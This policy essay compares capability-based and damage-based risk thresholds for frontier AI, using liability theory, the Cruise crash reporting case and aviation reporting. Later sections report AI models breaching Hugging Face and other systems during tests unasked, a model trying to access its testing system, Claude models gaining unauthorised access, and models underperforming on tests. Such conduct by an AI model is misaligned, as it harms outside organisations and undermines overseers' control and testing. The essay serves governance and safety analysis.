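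METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also covered Opus 4.1, which came out in August. METR's next sabotage review (2026) was much faster, partly because Anthropic published its own report six days after releasing the model. By the time of the review on automated research, Opus 4.7 had been available for three weeks. METR (2026) said the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's argument covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's review of the July models, described earlier, also came after Anthropic had newer ones.

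Evaluators could run these checks earlier if they worked inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risk also depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. It recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, starting with internal monitoring, security controls and the model's alignment. METR began a pilot of a version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February 2026 and published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Even with good access, the process took about three months, or nearly two of Epoch AI's seven-week intervals.

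#### Testers don't draw out the model's full ability

Independent tests of Claude Fable 5 had an unusual elicitation problem. Anthropic's filters blocked some prompts and, in the company's own apps, sent others to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

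Companies can test their own models without these filters, but the most realistic tests need experts and time. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this conclusion relied heavily on tests run by people. The newest automated test MCNAIR could find for that threshold dated from the release of Opus 4.8 in May.

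#### The tests become too easy

Testers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test is therefore least useful for comparing the models most likely to be dangerous.

METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need to do them. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to exceed 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR could still have recognised a much more capable model, but it stopped giving precise estimates in that range.

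When tests saturate and can no longer measure improvement, companies rely on weaker evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by the time of its February risk report, so its conclusion about automated research relied on a survey of 16 employees. By August, its best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company still rated the risk low, but with less confidence.

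The same thing has happened with manipulation. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that it had trained not to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals could not hide the model's ability. This version scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the high score was not clear evidence that the model could manipulate real people, because the test used simulations and Anthropic judged that it appeared saturated.

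#### Later tools make an old model more capable

A company tests a model with the software available at the time, and users may later combine the model with better software. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it works with. In the cyberattacks that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers used Claude through a programming tool that could carry out a series of actions. Testing Claude in an ordinary chat would not have measured what it could do with that tool.

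A model can cross a threshold long after its release without any change to its weights. The company can repeat its tests after release and can tighten access if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

#### The threshold itself is old

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Koessler and colleagues were already discussing in June 2024, shows how quickly a fixed number can become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the threshold. It scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, released the previous August, scores 150.0 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seven times as many. The GPT-5 compute figure is speculative, but if both estimates are roughly right, two almost equally capable models fall on opposite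 sides of the threshold.

Thresholds described in words last longer but can also become outdated. OpenAI's 2025 definitions were more than a year old when the company used them to rate Astra.

### What a false alarm costs

The usual objection to acting on early capability warnings is that many will be false. Anthropic put its stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 blocked harmless work in biology and security, and all users had to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. If a company withholds a model altogether, patients may wait longer for a medicine that the model could have helped researchers find.

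False alarms are also hard to identify, because a lack of attacks has several possible explanations. A cautious company can therefore keep an unnecessary restriction for years. Better laboratory trials or controlled access for trusted researchers could settle some of these cases.

The acceptable share of false alarms depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that holding back a safe model costs society $500 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $100 billion. If holding a model back would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%. As many as 199 out of 200 alarms could be false before the policy cost more than it saved.

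That calculation overstates the policy's benefit if the delay only postpones the loss. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If other developers are about to publish a comparable model without safeguards, holding one back may delay the loss by only a few months. Those months are valuable if hospitals, software companies or governments use them to prepare. Otherwise the public bears the cost of the delay and may suffer the loss anyway.

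Companies can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. gentic.news argues for intermediate warning levels, because a single threshold encourages companies to conclude that a model has not crossed it when the evidence is uncertain. An inconclusive test might lead to closer monitoring and restricted access to a few risky subjects, while stronger evidence might lead to a delay. Staged restrictions are also easier to lift when better evidence arrives.

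### Which harms can wait for a record?

Damage-based thresholds can work for frequent harms that a company can put right. If a shopping assistant handled a million sessions a day and overcharged the customer in one of every 100,000, it would produce about ten cases a day. A threshold of 50 verified cases could be met in under a week, plus the time needed to detect and report them. A capability test might never have found the fault, and waiting a week for the evidence would do little lasting harm because the company could then refund the customers and fix the problem.

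Capability thresholds are the better choice for rare, irreversible harms, despite the false alarms. The damage record will probably be empty when a company has to decide, and a single incident could kill thousands of people. Capability tests give a weaker warning once models score near the maximum, but the 20-attacker example suggests that it could take decades to get a better warning from the damage record.

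Some harms, including suicides and the spread of sexual images of children, are irreversible but frequent enough that a useful record of them builds up quickly. For these harms, a company should test each product before release against everything that has already gone wrong with similar products, and use its own damage record to find what those tests missed.

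## What does each kind of threshold reward companies for doing?

Testing a product against past incidents can reveal faults that are expensive to fix, so a company can save money by testing less. One way to examine a threshold is therefore to imagine a company that wants to stay in the lowest tier it can for the least money. Real companies also care about their reputations, and many of their staff care about safety, but people need protection most from the companies that care least, and those companies will look for the cheapest way to comply.

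### Keeping a clean damage record

A damage-based tier rewards a company for safeguards that work on real users. It also rewards releasing a product to a small group first and fixing faults before more people encounter them. It would have given X a reason to block requests to undress people before launching Grok's image editor, no matter how ordinary the underlying model was.

A company could also keep its record clean without preventing any harm. It could keep few logs and make complaints hard to submit. It could deny that its product caused the harm, which is easy when criminals have used several tools. It could pay victims to stay silent, so their cases never reach a database. It could also write contracts that make business customers responsible for their users, or publish a model's weights so that the harm happens on computers it can't monitor.

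### When the company can't pay or nobody sues

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A company that must pay for harm after it happens has a reason to be careful only to the extent that it expects to pay. Safety regulation sets the precautions in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

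The algebra is in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

Suppose the company has assets y, and victims sue with probability q. The company will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

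where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company will spend too little on care.

The effect is large for catastrophes. In the earlier invented example, an AI system had a 1% chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society an expected $500 million a year, but the company's own saving depends on how much it would have to pay after a disaster.

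| Company's assets | Chance of a successful lawsuit | Company's expected saving per year | Worth $200 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $500 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 100% | $100 million | No |
| $100 billion | 30% | $150 million | No |

The company gains from the safeguard only if its assets multiplied by the chance of a successful lawsuit exceed $40 billion. A severe pandemic could do more harm than even the richest company could pay for. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) later analysed companies that can't pay in full.

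Compulsory insurance is a common remedy, because an insurer can charge careless companies more. But this only works if the insurer can tell how careful a company is. An insurer would struggle to distinguish a 1% yearly chance of disaster from a 0.5% chance, since decades without a disaster would be consistent with either.

When harms are smaller and more frequent, the company can usually pay, but victims may not sue. Shavell's two reasons are that the harm may be hard to trace to its source and that it may be spread over many people. Both apply to AI fraud. In older surveys of mass-market fraud, only 5% of victims complained to the authorities. If the same share sued, a company that owed each victim $500 would expect to pay an average of $25 per victim.

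The lawsuit formula also applies to a damage-based tier if q is the chance that someone records the harm and traces it to the company, and y is the most the company can lose by moving up a tier. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway, the threat of a higher tier adds almost no deterrence. The chance of tracing harm is also very low when strangers run altered copies of an open-weight model, so testing the model before publication protects better than measuring the damage later.

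Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. Using liability and regulation together is therefore usually best, unless companies expect to pay so little in damages that liability adds nothing. Catastrophic AI harm may well be such a case.

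Shavell's argument favours capability thresholds for catastrophes, since they can require precautions before any damage occurs. But Shavell assumes that a regulator sets the standard and can enforce it. Frontier AI companies mostly write their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them, which gives them other ways to avoid the precautions.

### What Cruise left out

Even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete damage record. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

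Cruise employees met federal regulators by video the next morning and described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording of it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. They gave regulators a copy the same day, but Cruise's written report omitted the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, asserted that Cruise already knew about the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that a second report, on 11 October, also omitted it. Cruise first included it on 3 November, a month after the crash.

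Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. It also admitted filing a false record, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. The crash had much larger consequences for its business. California revoked its licence, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Fortune (2024) reported.

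Fines of this size may not make honesty the cheaper choice. Suppose an honest report would lead to a suspension that costs a company $100 million, and a company caught hiding the facts would face the same suspension plus a $2 million fine. Hiding them is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 98%. If the chance were 50%, the fine would have to be at least $100 million. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the risk to individuals, which can be considerable. Before the criminal case was settled, Cruise had made sure that the employees it identified as responsible no longer worked there, and prosecutors counted this in its favour.

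The consent order also made omissions easier to detect. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove in each postcode, along with software updates, known traffic violations and its own safety measures. A regulator with those figures can calculate a crash rate and question a company that reports suspiciously few crashes. An AI company could similarly report how many users and risky conversations it has.

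The order also addressed disputes about what had caused a crash by requiring Cruise to plan improvements to its reporting, including describing the part its driving system had played in each incident. Cruise had reviewed its past reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This is modest evidence that companies can find omissions by reviewing their past reports. NHTSA's general reporting rule covers both manufacturers and operators, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by having another company run the cars. AI developers and their business customers could both have a similar duty to report.

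A settlement with a regulator can require disclosure. When Cruise offered to settle a case before a Californian regulator in January 2024, a judge ordered it to attach a law firm's investigation of how it had dealt with regulators after the crash. Cruise (2024) told the regulator that it had made the investigation public. Private settlements with victims would need a separate rule, perhaps one that lets the parties keep the amount secret but requires them to report the facts. The Cruise case is weak evidence of how victims and AI companies would react to such a rule, because it involved a settlement with a regulator.

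### Protecting the people who report

Employees often notice a problem before anyone outside the company does, but they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for reporting it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced this difficulty when it invited pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report hazards after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people in December 1974. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that aviation groups opposed the programme because they didn't trust the FAA, which could also punish the people who reported. In 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, to act as an "honest broker".

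FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the present rules. NASA removes identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as a receipt. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives any fine or licence suspension if the reporter

- filed within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it,
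- broke the rule by mistake, and
- had no recorded violation in the previous five years.

These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the reporter's name.

People sent NASA 16,000 reports in less than three years. The system's designers had expected 2,000 a year but received more than 5,000. The system now receives more than 10,000 a month and has produced over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

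In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement cases against airline pilots, but it said that the immunity that came with reporting had prevented another 116. One airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Defenders of the immunity replied that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement, and a congressman calculated that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time. In 1979 the two sides compromised by limiting the immunity, which had covered everyone involved, to the person who reported.

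European experience is better evidence that protection affects reporting, because the rules changed in both directions. In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose reports under a freedom of information law, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). In 2001 a new law made reporting confidential and free from punishment. Reports of problems in flight then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). That rise can't be credited to protection alone, because the law also made reporting compulsory. In the Netherlands, reports from air traffic controllers fell by 50% after prosecutors brought a case against three of them over a 1998 incident, according to the journalist Moxon.

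More reports can help regulators find what to fix, though they don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Danish reports drew attention to aircraft entering runways without permission, and the aviation authority began a campaign against these incursions in autumn 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The early rise may partly reflect better reporting.

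A system like NASA's would be nearly useless for assigning an AI model to a tier. NASA warns that voluntary reports have unknown biases and give only a lower bound on the number of events. The programme also removed airlines' names and aircraft models from the data to win the support of aviation groups in the 1970s. An AI regulator would therefore need a confidential channel for learning about faults and a separate, compulsory one for rating products. The confidential channel should protect an engineer who reports a broken filter without excusing the company for the resulting harm.

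Anthropic has an internal channel of this kind. It says staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates, but Anthropic decides whether to tell the public about a serious breach.

### Making a capable model look weaker

A capability-based tier rewards a company for testing early and studying threats carefully. Early tests leave time to build safeguards before release. A good threat model can show that an AI system lacks an ability an attacker would need, so the company can release it without expensive restrictions.

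The company can also avoid restrictions by trying less hard to find the ability. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, and a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts. A test that allows one attempt puts the model well below the threshold. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If an attacker could make ten attempts and recognise the successful one, the one-attempt result would be accurate but misleading.

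Narrow tests have a similar effect, for example if a company tests a model only on well-known pathogens when the concern is new ones. Models may also underperform on tests without being told to.

In December 2025 METR found that only seven of twelve company policies included a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities. Companies can also have sensible reasons to loosen their testing commitments. In 2024 Anthropic began allowing six months, rather than three, of improvements to a trained model before another full assessment, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. A company that just wanted to test less could give the same explanation.

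Independent review is the main remedy. METR noticed that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which is evidence that such review can work. But reviewers need enough access and time to repeat the important tests, and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and says they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. GovAI points out that the policy requires such reviews only under narrow conditions, and that the company otherwise sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

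### Rewording a threshold as a model approaches it

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. A company in that position can also change the threshold or reduce what crossing it requires.

Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can compare their timing with the reasons it gives.

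| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state | Weapons misuse at scale is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and few employees could steal a model |
| 24 February 2026 | Radiological and nuclear weapons leave the list of risks | None, according to GovAI |
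| 2 April 2026 | New criteria for judging whether AI has automated research | To match the threshold's original intent more closely |
| 8 July 2026 | The research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI | Progress might then continue at the same pace instead of accelerating |

The first of these changes came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The timing looks convenient, but the reason is plausible, because a jailbreak that anyone can copy could reach more people than one dishonest employee could. However, a thief who published the stolen weights would also give many people a model without safeguards.

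The February rewrite made a larger change to the threshold for AI research. The old policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic had promised that if a model crossed it, the company would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped that promise and kept only a higher threshold, for compressing two years of progress into one. A company could plausibly automate an entry-level researcher's work well before it doubled the pace of the whole field, so the change removed an early warning.

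The July change excluded one more situation and came a week before the date covered by Anthropic's next risk report. That report put the acceleration at less than twofold. Yet Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, so the new wording did not let it avoid doing so for long. Declaring this may have been easier because the company no longer promised to pause. Companies also sometimes accept costly safeguards while the evidence is still uncertain, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

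A revision can also make a policy stricter. Google added its tracked levels for less severe dangers in April 2026, and Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. (OpenAI's rewrite, which began as one of its models neared a threshold, belongs to the next section.)

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and explains that outsiders need change logs with reasons to tell this from legitimate adaptation. Anthropic's log shows that such logs help but aren't enough. Readers can see when the company changed its insider rule and dispute the reason it gave, but they can't properly assess the removal of nuclear weapons because the log gives no reason for it. A stronger rule would be to judge each model by the thresholds in force when its training began. If the company had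 since found a mistake in a threshold, it could publish the result under both versions.

California's law can unintentionally reward vague promises. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that commits to a precise test can clearly break its promise, but one that promises to test "as appropriate" probably can't. The state could fix this by setting minimum content for the thresholds, so that a company couldn't lower its legal risk by promising less.

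### Citing competitors as a reason to proceed

Successive versions of Anthropic's policy have made its safeguards depend more on what competitors do. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to cases where any rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started from strict safeguards and allowed exceptions, whereas version 3 starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

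Every company can argue that pausing achieves little while its rivals continue. Suppose a rule lets each company release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk already created by other companies' models. After ten such releases, the total risk could be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its original level, even though every company followed the rule.

Anthropic has some protections against this. If it relies on the argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If a competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it. This could encourage companies to improve together, but Anthropic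 doesn't promise to delay a release while it catches up.

GovAI's researchers viewed version 3 rather negatively at first but became more positive. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an openly weaker promise with regular risk reports, including reports on some models that only staff use.

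Their preference is reasonable as a judgement about honesty, but it doesn't solve the problem of competition. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate. GovAI responds that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation. There is good reason to expect common rules to help, since they would remove the advantage of being the least careful, but there is still little evidence from AI. A national rule would also leave competitors abroad free to proceed.

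### Do capability tiers give credit for safeguards?

Another objection is that capability tiers give companies no credit for safeguards. Two equally capable models would be in the same tier even if one company spent $50 million on safeguards and the other spent $5 million. A damage-based tier would reward the first company if its safeguards prevented more harm.

The usual reply is that company policies assess safeguards separately. OpenAI's framework lets it release a High-tier model once safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and Google defines its critical levels by the danger a model may pose without safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. A company with good safeguards can therefore release its model, which is worth far more to it than a lower tier.

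Keeping the two assessments separate can also help protect a model's weights from theft. If strong filters moved a model into a lower tier, the company might relax the security around its weights, even though a thief could run the stolen model without the filters.

The reply answers most of the objection, but a company usually gets either full credit for its safeguards or none. Once it has judged them adequate, it gains little under the policy by improving them. It would have a reason to keep improving them if it could offer the model to more users, or for riskier tasks, each time the safeguards withstood a harder independent test.

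Companies may also overrate their safeguards when a release depends on them. Even a well-designed safeguard can be missing where the company assumes it is running, as Anthropic's biological weapons filters were from contractor chats for eleven months. Attacks by outsiders are the best available check. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 although the bug bounty had found none, which is a good reason not to let the company choose all the testers.

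## What did the cyber incidents of 2026 change in the ratings?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early August, tests suggested that a different OpenAI model, Astra, might belong in OpenAI's highest tier for cybersecurity capability. Because OpenAI had to respond to real harm and to a capability warning within a few weeks, the episode is a useful test of both kinds of threshold, but the overlap makes it harder to tell which evidence caused which response.

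### From High to Critical

OpenAI had already given a High cybersecurity rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. An unreleased research model of comparable scale was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the incident | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
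| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Capability tests |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, described new monitoring and promised to rewrite its framework | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New security rules were in place |
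| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical | Capability tests |

The incident did not move Sol to a higher tier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published after the breach, still described Sol as High rather than Critical.

The incidents changed the protection that a model of Sol's ability needs inside OpenAI. The research model was never meant for release, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for Critical models, so the rules required none for this one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) closed part of this gap by requiring monitoring whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests.

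### Which evidence caused which response?

Some of the responses clearly followed from the incident. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, isolated its test environments more strictly, and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run.

Capability tests led to the measures specific to Astra, which had no part in the breach. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool use, including outside training and testing. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

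OpenAI gave differing accounts of the two-week training pause. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). In September, however, OpenAI said the pause came after the incident and served to strengthen its training systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some training in response to the incident. Most likely, OpenAI learned from the breach what to repair, and Astra made the repairs more urgent. OpenAI also had a reason to present the pause as planned policy, which sounds better than damage control.

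The framework rewrite also had two causes. Most of the framework dated from 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that models were now approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI would probably have needed new rules for such models even if nobody had been harmed. But the breach showed that models below the Critical threshold could do harm during testing, which Astra's test results alone would not have revealed.

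### Did earlier tests give enough warning?

The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that such an ability was foreseeable from existing tests and expert assessments. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a company that tests AI for cybersecurity risks, had found that Sol could discover unknown flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks showed both models far above the earlier trend.

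Epoch AI made this argument in hindsight, when it was easy to see which results mattered, and it accepted that the exact details would have been hard to predict. But the test results came before the breach, and OpenAI had taken them seriously enough to give Sol a High rating. The capability tests were therefore a fair warning, at least about ability.

They gave much less warning that models would attack a real company when nobody had asked them to. Epoch AI treated that as a separate matter from ability. An earlier hint came when the AI Security Institute mistakenly gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the testing system. A rating based on what a model can do for a malicious user doesn't measure how often the model will misbehave without one.

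OpenAI also failed to act on what it knew. Constantin reported that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI did not monitor the research model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had left out the tests that led to the breach. It later estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

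In late May, about six weeks before the breach, a team at OpenAI noticed models getting internet access they were not supposed to have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The company had records of near misses, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand their significance.

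The breach also showed that capability testing can be dangerous. OpenAI ran its models without the safeguards it gives customers to find out the most they could do. When the company later repeated the test conditions with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. An accurate capability rating may therefore require unusually dangerous conditions, so the test environment needs strong protection before anyone knows the result.

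### Why Astra became Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

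OpenAI based its September decision on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but the company worried that Astra's training data had contained some of the answers. So it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating.

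Outside tests showed a similar jump in ability, although they also found limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on a test of real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

People could reasonably disagree about whether these scores show an ability to attack "many" well-protected systems. But a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions for Critical, and stronger evidence about the other condition came out in December.

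The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last attempt, and Sol failed every time.

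GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate is above about 78%, with 95% confidence, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had expected the test to hold up "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

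These results support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical, because Zero Energy tests almost exactly the second way of reaching the threshold. Sol's failures also support leaving it at High. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had their safeguards switched off, faced no security team, and got a head start from a setup error. The test therefore tells us what Astra can do under favourable conditions, but much less about what a member of the public could do with it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

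OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, judging that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The company planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

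OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic said testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company arranged for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

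Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but nobody can calculate a useful rate of harm without knowing how many of the runs gave a model both internet access and a reason to attack something. A letter published by US congressman Casar's office included questions about which models, tests and dates the review covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

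In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's August report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as The Next Web quoted it, but raised the level because it had become less certain.

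This was a sensible use of the incidents, because they gave Anthropic a reason to trust its central argument less, even though they did not prove it wrong. Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that there was enough uncertainty to justify "low" even for someone who accepted the company's main claims. He also thought it odd that Anthropic's report had no separate category for cyberattacks, which meant that the incidents affected a rating for misalignment and not one for hacking ability.

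According to rud.is, Anthropic also raised its risk level for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after it discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters. Both changes were based on evidence that protections had failed, not on how much damage anyone had suffered.

### What would a damage scale have recorded?

The documented losses at Hugging Face were limited. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken limited private data and login credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. It said the models had also used four accounts on four other services and got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The report lists no injuries and does not estimate the financial cost of the damage.

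Hugging Face's staff must have spent time and money responding to the breach. If the total loss was $5 million, it would be level 3 on the five-level severity scale described earlier, but only 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts that law's definition of catastrophic harm. The breach would not have reached a damage-based threshold set anywhere near $1 billion.

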